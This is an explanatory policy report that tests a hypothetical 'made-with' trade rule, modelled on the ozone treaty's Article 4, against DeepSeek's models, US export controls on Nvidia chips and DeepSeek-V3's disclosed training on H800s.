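# DeepSeek's models as a test of input-based controls on AI

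## DeepSeek, its chips and the US export rules

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops large language models and publishes most of them for anyone to download. It trained its best-known models on chips from the American company Nvidia, while the US government was repeatedly changing which Nvidia chips could be exported to China. Nvidia designed some of DeepSeek's chips to comply with the US rules at the time. Others allegedly reached DeepSeek in violation of those rules. DeepSeek disputes some of these allegations and has not answered others.

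This history makes DeepSeek a useful test of a trade rule that would restrict a finished AI model because its developer used restricted chips to make it. US export controls, by contrast, restrict the chips themselves.

### The company and its models

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that traded on the predictions of computer models. High-Flyer dates from 2015, and DeepSeek began as Fire-Flyer, the fund's deep-learning research branch, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. The fund had been stockpiling graphics processors for years and building supercomputers from them to analyze financial data. Liang started buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021 and founded DeepSeek in 2023, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025).

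The Edge Singapore reports that the fund High-Flyer held 10,000 Nvidia processors in 2021, before the US bans. DeepSeek used those processors for its computing power, and High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's work. By November 2026, DeepSeek had also raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in a second financing round led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.

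DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on December 26, 2024. R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, followed on January 20, 2025, and within a week it had helped set off a sharp fall in US technology shares. V3.1 came out in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. These release dates come from the list in DeepSeek's developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2025).

DeepSeek previewed V4 in two sizes on April 24, 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and V4-Flash has 284 billion (DeepSeek, 2026). Both are "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text, 49 billion in V4-Pro and 13 billion in V4-Flash. DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash in September. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and can interpret images. The company said it beat leading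 American models on some tests (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). The newest language model on the list is V4.1-Flash-1017, an October 17 update that DeepSeek described as faster and less wordy (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

### What a chip does in training, and what comes out

A model's parameters are also called its weights. When someone types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

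Training finds useful values for the model's weights. It begins with initialization, which fills the model with pseudorandom values, so its first predictions are noise. The training software runs passages of text through the model, compares each predicted token with the real one, and calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights by a small amount and moves on to the next batch. A large training run goes through trillions of tokens.

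Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does a great many such operations at once. Researchers measure training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × (active weights) × (training tokens).

Training a model with 10 billion active weights on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training, and in practice developers get perhaps 40% of that. A single H100 would take almost five years to train the model, while a thousand would take less than two days if they could share the work without loss.

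Chips working together on a model have to exchange results at every step, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful arithmetic. Their performance therefore depends on the speed of the links between them and on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory, as well as on the speed of arithmetic. US export rules have used each of these measures at one time or another.

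Training a model produces a file of numbers that contains no part of any chip. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) lists V4-Pro as an 865-gigabyte download and V4-Flash as a 160-gigabyte one, so V4-Flash fits on an ordinary external drive.

Many AI companies keep the file of a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model. DeepSeek posts the file on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which is what "open weights" or "open release" means in practice. V4 carries the MIT license, a standard software license that lets anyone copy, alter and sell the material, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model without DeepSeek's involvement or knowledge. DeepSeek sometimes releases the weights a little later than the service. The August version of V4-Pro was at first available only through DeepSeek's servers, and the weights followed (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek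 V4 Pro 0813*). An open release need not include the training data or any record of the machines used for training.

### US chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It works mainly through licenses. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a Chinese buyer must apply for one, and BIS reviews the application under a published policy. If that policy is a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. US controls apply to those chips partly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment.

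Since 2023 the central measure in the US export rules has been total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

| Date | Event | Property of the chip measured | Position for sales to China |
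|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits | Arithmetic speed times bit length (4,800 or more) and link speed (600 GB/s or more), both required | A100 and H100 need a license |
| Early 2023 | Nvidia introduces the H800 | The same two; link speed cut to about 400 GB/s | H800 needs no license |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | TPP, and TPP per square millimeter of chip; link speed dropped | H800 needs a license |
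| 2024 | Nvidia sells the H20 | TPP of about 2,370, just below a limit of 2,400 | H20 needs no license |
| April 2025 | US government notifies Nvidia of a new requirement | Memory bandwidth and link speed | H20 needs a license |
| July–August 2025 | US government agrees to license the H20 | No new measure | H20 sales possible under license |
| January 2026 | New review policy for the H200 and its equivalents | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200 needs a license; case-by-case review |
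| January 2026 onward | Older policy stays in place for Blackwell | TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s for a B200, above both limits | License needed; presumption of denial |

The first limits stopped sales of both the H100 and its less powerful predecessor, the A100, as the reporter Eduardo Baptista points out. But a chip needed a license only if it exceeded the thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore left the H100's computing speed largely unchanged, slowed the links, and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on the H800, which is the standard example of a compliant chip, one that a manufacturer designs to fall just outside an export rule.

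BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test. The H800's processing power alone put it far over the limit, and within days the US government told Nvidia to apply the new requirement to the chip immediately. The H800 had been on sale for well under a year. The revision let Chinese companies keep and use the H800s they already owned, so a Chinese data center could contain two identical H800s, one sold lawfully in the summer of 2023 and one sold without the required license in 2024. High-Flyer's 2021 purchases also predated the controls. Nvidia's leading data center chip at the time was the A100, which BIS did not restrict until 2022.

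Nvidia's next compliant chip, the H20, had much less arithmetic power but fast memory, which suits it more to running a finished model than to training a new one. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200, a later chip of the same generation. In April 2025 the US government imposed a license requirement on the H20 based on memory and link speeds, which the 2023 revision had not counted. By August it was granting licenses under an arrangement that gave the government 15% of the revenue.

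The opening for the H200 is wider but comes with many conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on January 15, 2026. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay American orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of each batch. Tang and Tran explain that because the chips must pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, the government can also collect a 25% tariff on them. They report an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s under the policy. How many they buy depends partly on Beijing, which has been approving imports selectively and has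 reportedly tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips.

The H100, H800, H20 and H200 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. There was no such opening for its successor, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and GB200. Some Blackwell chips may still have reached Chinese companies through a different gap in the rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. That left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia still needed a license to buy Blackwell chips. On May 31, 2026, the department issued guidance that the requirement covers companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). It was unclear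 how many chips had been shipped in the intervening year, and the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

### Renting chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

All of these controls concern the movement of hardware. A company can also train a model by remote access, renting time on chips in another country's data center. Until November 2026 this was largely open to Chinese companies. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in a third country could therefore rent out chips to customers in places where the same chips could not be shipped without a license.

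Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad, for example from Megaspeed, a Singapore company with access to data centers in Southeast Asia that US officials also suspect of diverting chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Tang and Tran, writing in February 2026, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls were supposed to stop. By then the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, but the Senate had not.

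The administration acted first. On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

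The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to certain data centers anywhere in the world. It applies when the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that already has its chips also needs a license if it later takes on such a customer. The bureau will review applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

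"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s if one simply adds up the chips' individual ratings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies across "linked" data centers, which share resources over a network and operate as a unit, so splitting the work between sites does not necessarily avoid it. The law firm recommends that companies consider submitting comments on both the threshold and how TPP is added up.

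A second provision extends the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

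Both provisions took effect on November 19, 2026, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day allowance if they meet certain conditions. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so details may still change.

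It is fairly clear that, before November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import a Blackwell chip could usually rent one, though some of these rentals may not have been lawful. The new rule contains assertions about the legal status of past data center deployments that served Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster describes as "significant but contestable".

### From the chip to the model

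The November rule addresses AI models more directly than the earlier controls, since its stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced systems. But its license requirement still applies to hardware. If a developer trains a model on chips it should not have had, the rule provides for action against suppliers and data centers but does not make the model a restricted good.

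The US government has other ways to restrict a model. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued an order in October 2026 that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement. The order depends on who made the model, so it would also apply to one that DeepSeek had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 directly controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed that category of weights from the control list.

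A made-with rule, as the term is used here, is a trade rule that restricts a product because of what its maker used to produce it, even if none of that input remains in the product. In this case the product is an AI model, and the restricted input, called the controlled input, is an advanced AI chip. For each of DeepSeek's models, one can ask whether such a rule would have covered it, what a government would have had to prove, and what enforcement could have achieved once copies of the weights were on computers all over the world.

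The result of the test depends heavily on which chips count as controlled inputs. Under a *type reading*, a chip counts if its type was on the control list when the developer trained the model, however the developer obtained it. Under a *breach reading*, a chip counts only if it reached the developer in violation of export law. Under an *origin reading*, any chip made with US technology counts, whether or not the sale was legal.

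Suppose a Chinese company bought an H800 in June 2023 and trained a model on it in 2024. The chip does not count under the breach reading, because the sale broke no rule. It does count under the type reading, because BIS had listed the H800 before the training took place. It also counts under the origin reading, and would have even if BIS had never revised its limits.

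## The ozone treaty's clause on products made with controlled substances

The central idea of the made-with rule comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and to blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. The treaty also covers halons, used mainly to fight fires, and several other groups of chemicals.

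CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape. If a factory could move to a country outside the treaty and keep selling to its old customers, the treaty would achieve much less. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the treaty's trade restrictions were therefore meant to encourage every country to join and to discourage companies from moving production to countries that had not joined.

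### Three steps in Article 4

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with "non-parties", meaning countries that have not joined it. The treaty's secretariat, part of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), publishes the current text as *Article 4*. The article begins with the chemicals themselves, requiring parties to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-parties as of January 1, 1990, and exports to non-parties as of January 1, 1993.

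The second step covers products that contain the chemicals. Parties had to list such products and then ban imports of them from non-parties, although a party could opt out by objecting to the list. UNEP's *Annex D* (1991) lists only six kinds of product: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for making plastics). A refrigerator falls under the ban only if its cooling system or insulation contains a listed chemical, which an inspector can check.

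The third step, in paragraph 4, covers products "produced with, but not containing, controlled substances". A made-with rule for AI would imitate this clause, which was in the treaty from the start. The 1987 wording, which the secretariat also publishes as UNEP's *Article 4*, gave the parties five years to determine whether banning or restricting such products was feasible. If it was, they had to draw up a list. This required less of them than the second step did. The OECD study explains that a huge range of products then involved CFCs at some stage of manufacture, "from electronics to flash frozen food".

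### Why the parties did not use the third step

The standard example is a circuit board. In the 1980s, factories often washed boards in a solvent such as CFC-113 to remove the sticky residue left by soldering. The solvent then evaporated, and some of it could escape into the air, but little or none stayed on the board.

Suppose two such boards arrive at a port, one washed in CFC-113 and the other in water. They look and work the same. If the customs service stops all circuit boards from non-parties, it also penalizes the factory that switched to water. To stop only the board washed in CFC-113, it needs evidence of how each board was washed, which the boards themselves probably do not provide.

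In 1992 the parties asked their technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, to study whether the third step was feasible (UNEP's *Decision IV/27*). The panel reasoned that because the finished product no longer contains the chemical, a government can either look for trace residues or inspect the manufacturing process (UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee*, 1993).

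Testing might have worked for a limited number of products. Inspectors could have screened samples with portable gas chromatographs, which separate a sample into its chemical components, and sensitive detectors can find CFCs at a few parts per billion. However, there was no internationally accepted procedure for taking and testing samples, and no agreed amount of residue above which a product counted as "made with" a CFC. Some tests would also have destroyed the product.

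The panel concluded that detection was not technically or economically feasible for electronic and metal parts cleaned with solvents. It suggested that, in theory, the dirt left on a part could be examined for a chemical "fingerprint" of the solvent, but it knew of no study that had investigated this.

Inspecting factories was no easier. The panel thought it would be practical only if the exporting companies and their governments cooperated, and those governments had by definition stayed out of the treaty. Deciding where to look would also have been very difficult, because virtually every product in trade might have had a component made with a controlled chemical. Customs officers could not have relied on product codes to pick out the right shipments.

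The import ban would also have come late. Even if the parties had agreed to it in 1993, it could not have begun until about late 1996, almost three years after developed countries were due to stop producing halons and most of a year after they were due to stop producing CFCs. Nearly all the countries that were major manufacturers of these products had joined the treaty anyway.

Stephen Andersen, a co-chair of the panel, presented the findings to a working group in Geneva, which recommended against a ban (UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993)). The parties adopted the recommendation by consensus at their fifth meeting, in Bangkok on November 17–19, 1993, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they declared that it was "not feasible to impose a ban or restriction" on such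 imports "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the issue regularly.

The parties' stated objection was thus practical. They did not reject the principle of restricting a product because of how it was made, and paragraph 4 is still in the treaty. According to the 1997 OECD study, it was possible but unlikely that the parties would ever activate the paragraph.

Domestic law has used similar wording. A US federal rule on ozone-depleting substances, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, lists any plastic foam product that is "manufactured with or contains" certain chemicals, with an exception for some foam on the external tanks of space vehicles. Foam is easier to check than a circuit board because some of the gas can stay in its bubbles. A government can also demand records from a factory on its own territory, which it cannot easily do abroad.

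Some evidence suggests that Article 4 had an effect before the parties made their decision. South Korea's production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and according to the OECD study, the country could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty's trade provisions threatened its access to the US and European markets. Korea joined in 1992. It is hard to say how much the third step contributed, because Korea had other reasons to join, including the prospect of financial and technical help. Still, an electronics exporter had good reason to worry about a clause on products made with CFCs, even if nobody yet knew how to enforce it.

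### Four things to prove about a model

Adapted to AI, the clause might read as follows: countries that have agreed to control advanced chips will ban or restrict imports of AI models from outside the agreement if the developer made them with controlled chips. This is hypothetical, since the US controls on DeepSeek's chips are national law and have no equivalent of the treaty's membership. To apply the rule to a particular model, a government would have to prove four things:

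1. The model comes from a state outside the agreement.
2. The chip is a controlled input.
3. The developer used the chip to make the model.
4. Someone is importing the model.

The Montreal Protocol has fairly detailed rules on which countries to treat as non-parties. A country that has joined the treaty but has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. But the parties can exempt a non-party that submits data showing that it complies with the controls anyway. In Bangkok they extended an exemption for Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey, which had not finished ratifying an amendment, provided they submitted data on their compliance during 1993.

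If China did not join a chip agreement, DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, would be based in a non-party. The harder case is a Chinese developer that trains its model on rented chips in Malaysia. Article 4 applies to imports "from" a non-party, and it is usually clear where a refrigerator comes from. For a model, the agreement would have to specify whether origin depends on the location of the data center or of the developer's headquarters. If it depended on the data center and Malaysia was a member, the rule would not cover the model. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access avoids this problem because it is based on the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent.

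The third element, use, raises the question of quantity that the panel could not answer for CFCs. Training the model in the earlier example takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do 1% of that in about 17 days. If the developer did the other 99% on uncontrolled chips, did it make the model "with" the H100? A rule could set a minimum share of the training compute, but then a government would have to prove the share as well as the use. It would also have to decide whether to count failed runs and small experiments, which can shape a model without contributing any of its final weights.

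For the fourth element, the ozone treaty could rely on customs services that already inspected goods at the border. Even so, one delegation at the Geneva meeting said that its country's customs union with several developing countries would make it impossible to keep out various products that used CFCs, although another replied that the country had clear options. A model, by contrast, can be downloaded without passing through customs. It can also stay on the developer's servers abroad and send back only its answers, so the rule would need to define whether such use counts as importing the model.

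### Which chips count as controlled inputs

The second element depends on the choice between the type, breach and origin readings. The table applies them to four cases.

| Chip and its use | Type reading: on the control list at the time of training | Breach reading: reached the developer in violation of export law | Origin reading: made with US technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 bought in 2021, used for training in 2024 | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
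| H20 bought lawfully and used for training in 2024 | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| H100 smuggled into China and used for training in 2024 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| B200 in a Malaysian data center, rented lawfully for training in 2025 | Counts | Does not count | Counts |

The ozone treaty is closest to the type reading. UNEP's *Article 1* defines a controlled substance as one that appears in the treaty's annexes, "whether existing alone or in a mixture". The definition doesn't depend on how the owner obtained the substance. Paragraph 4 would have treated a factory that washed its circuit boards in lawfully purchased CFC-113 the same as one that used smuggled CFC-113.

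The type reading adds a date, which Article 4 lacks. US chip limits have changed repeatedly, so the reading has to specify the list in force during training. Paragraph 4 does not specify how to treat a product made with a chemical before the treaty listed that chemical. The parties never drew up the list of products, so they never had to settle the point.

The breach reading is arguably fairer to developers, because it leaves lawful purchases alone. But it requires a government to prove the history of individual chips, which can be difficult, as the ozone treaty's experience with halon suggests. After the phase-out, suppliers could still sell recycled halon, but new production for developed countries was supposed to end. Gary Taylor, a co-chair of the treaty's halons committee, told the Geneva meeting that recycled and new halon could be chemically indistinguishable. A cylinder's legal status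 therefore depended on its paperwork. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licenses for imports and exports of controlled chemicals, partly because smugglers could pass off illegal shipments as legal ones.

Two identical H800s present much the same problem if only one was sold lawfully. Chips carry serial numbers that could link them to sales records, but these help only if an investigator can find out which chips the developer used. An investigator who has only the finished model has no serial numbers to look up.

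The origin reading has no real counterpart in Article 4, which applies regardless of who produced the CFC. It is closer to the US foreign direct product rule. Of the three readings, it would be the easiest to satisfy for Nvidia chips, since Nvidia designs them all in the United States. It is also by far the broadest. It would restrict even a model that a company trained entirely on lawfully bought H20s, so it would be hard to defend as a response to evasion.

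### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with ozone is strongest on the problem that defeated the third step, which is that the product doesn't contain the input. A model's weights contain no part of the chip that calculated them, just as a circuit board cleaned with solvent retains little or none of it. Unless the weights carry some indirect trace of the chip, a government has to rely on evidence about how the developer trained the model. Inspecting a data center in China would require cooperation from the Chinese government, which would have little reason to help.

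In some respects the AI version would be easier to administer. Almost any product manufactured in 1993 might have been made using a CFC at some stage, while few companies train models at DeepSeek's scale. Members of an agreement could investigate those models individually and list them by name, so officials would not have to prove again for every copy that a chip was used. Chips also last for years, whereas a solvent may be gone within minutes. Developers sometimes publish what hardware they used, as DeepSeek did for V3.

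The controls also differ in purpose. Developed countries in the ozone treaty were giving up CFCs themselves, and developing countries had agreed to follow later. American developers, however, would go on training models on H100s and B200s while the rule kept out foreign models made with the same chips. China could reasonably regard that as protection for American companies, whatever the security case for it.

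The comparison fails most clearly because a model can be copied at practically no cost. A single copy that gets through can supply everyone else in the country, whereas an importer whose circuit boards are seized by customs has to buy more, and the factory has to make them. The pressure on the exporter also differs. Korea stood to lose sales if its customers refused its boards, but a developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from a download.

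## DeepSeek-V3: disclosed training on H800 chips

A government applying a made-with rule would usually find the third element, that the developer used a particular chip, the hardest to prove. For V3 this is easy, because DeepSeek published the type and number of chips it used to train the model.

### What DeepSeek published

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek (2024) said that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 2,048 H800s. It measured the work in GPU hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and a GPU hour is one such chip running for an hour.)

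| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training: learning to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Meta used 39.3 million H100 hours to train its Llama 3.1 models, about 14 times the GPU hours reported for DeepSeek-V3, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*.

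The $5.6 million total drew a lot of skepticism, partly because it is easy to mistake for the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the GPU hours by an assumed rental price. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the cluster as DeepSeek's own, so the total does not show what the machines cost to buy. DeepSeek also stated that the figure excludes its earlier research and its experiments on architecture, algorithms and data.

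Those experiments can be large. For example, DeepSeek tested V3's number format by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates that AI developers usually use more computing power for such work than for the final run.

Applying a made-with rule that counted experiments would require information that DeepSeek has not provided. Stanford CRFM found no figure for the total computing power used to develop DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also had access to High-Flyer's older Nvidia processors and may have used some of them for experiments.

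### Checking the figures

Dividing the total hours by the number of chips gives the length of the training run:

2,788,000 GPU hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days.

Pre-training alone comes to 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that this stage took less than two months. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek staff (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the cluster's measured speed as 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens also take 54 days.

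The rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹ active parameters) × (14.8 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the US rule on model weights. Zhao and colleagues put the work at about 250 billion operations per token, which makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, and this probably explains most of the difference.

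To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million GPU hours, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is around 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, a normal rate for a large training run. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the chips ran at only about 17% of that peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* assumed a version of the H800 with a lower peak and got 23%. It concluded that there was no evidence of underreporting and that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this kind.

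These checks show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but not that the chips were H800s. An H100 does this kind of arithmetic at the same speed, so a cluster of 2,048 H100s would pass the same checks.

They could expose some false claims, though. If DeepSeek had instead named the H20, which it could buy without a license in 2024, its claim could not have been true. The H20's TPP of about 2,370 corresponds to a peak of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than the 340 trillion that each chip had to average. But a developer that wanted to mislead could avoid this contradiction by reporting more chips or leaving out the hours.

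### What the H800 lacked

According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic and the speed of its NVLink connections "for regulatory compliance". Speed at 64-bit arithmetic matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for language models. NVLink, which connects chips in the same machine, was slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

DeepSeek's machines hold eight H800s each. NVLink connects the chips within a machine at 400 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions, so each chip can send at most 200, and about 160 in practice. Data travels between machines over InfiniBand, a slower network, at up to 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. DeepSeek gave every machine eight network cards, one per chip, to make up for some of the lost NVLink speed.

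Communication is a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model. Most of V3's layers contain 256 "experts", or blocks of parameters. Each token uses eight of these, plus one further expert that all tokens share. DeepSeek spread the experts across 64 chips in eight machines, so it had to send almost every token to other chips and back in each of these layers. In a deliberately pessimistic calculation, Epoch AI assumed that all this traffic went over InfiniBand. Sending the tokens to their experts on the forward pass would alone have taken 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass, which computes the adjustments to the weights, communication could have taken longer than the whole training run did.

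DeepSeek's engineers reduced this overhead in several ways. They avoided splitting individual multiplications across chips, a common technique that relies heavily on NVLink. They also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of 16-bit ones and in theory double the speed of the arithmetic. Sending tokens to the experts in 8-bit form halved the traffic in that direction.

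Using 8-bit numbers introduces rounding errors, which can build up over thousands of additions. In a preliminary test on random tables of numbers, DeepSeek found that the H800's method of adding 8-bit products caused errors of up to nearly 2%. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, moved the running totals into a more precise format at short intervals, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. On the two smaller test models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the training error with 16-bit arithmetic.

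Even so, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek therefore wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which handles two batches of text at once so that a chip can work on one while data from the other is in transit. This hides most of the communication time, but each chip has to set aside up to 20 of its processing units for moving data.

DeepSeek also changed the model, limiting each token in V3 to experts on at most four machines. A token crosses the InfiniBand network once for each machine, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. Without the limit, a token's eight experts could sit on eight different machines, so the limit cuts the maximum number of crossings from eight to four.

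This limit on routing reflects, in a small way, the hardware used to train V3, and anyone who studies the model's design can see it. But it is weak evidence that the chips were H800s. NVLink is about four times as fast as InfiniBand on DeepSeek's machines and would be about nine times as fast on H100s, so a developer with H100s would have at least as much reason to limit traffic over InfiniBand.

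The H800's slower links did not stop DeepSeek from training a strong model. The number of chips may have constrained it more. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

### Nvidia's technical help

DeepSeek may not have done all this engineering alone. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on January 28, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited records his committee had obtained from Nvidia and wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency. He argued that this help allowed DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance out of H800s and undermined the export controls. He added that Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's technology to business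 customers as a ready-made package. The records cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story published in The Standard.

The letter quotes Nvidia's records twice on who did the engineering. One quotation credits the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The other reads "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Both appear word for word in DeepSeek's technical report, where they describe DeepSeek's own work, so Nvidia's employees may just have been quoting the report to their colleagues.

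The first phrase nevertheless made headlines, such as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). But Moolenaar also wrote that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time, and that Nvidia treated it as a commercial partner deserving of "standard technical support", which sounds like less than joint design. The committee may well have other records that show more involvement.

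In its published reply, Nvidia addressed the letter's discussion of the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models, but neither confirmed nor denied the technical help. The company said that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". According to SpaceDaily, an Nvidia spokesperson added that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors".

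Help of this kind would not change the result for V3 under a made-with rule, because the rule covers chips but not advice. It could still be important evidence. If Nvidia's engineers worked with DeepSeek on the cluster, they probably know which chips were in it. Nvidia is an American company, so US authorities could question it without China's cooperation.

### Applying the three readings

Under the type reading, the result depends on whether DeepSeek trained V3 after BIS listed the H800 in October 2023. V3 builds on DeepSeek's previous model, V2, whose paper Epoch AI dates to June 2024. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after a training run of about two months, so it almost certainly trained the model that year, and the type reading covers V3. The share of training that must have used H800s doesn't affect this result, since DeepSeek attributed the whole final run to them.

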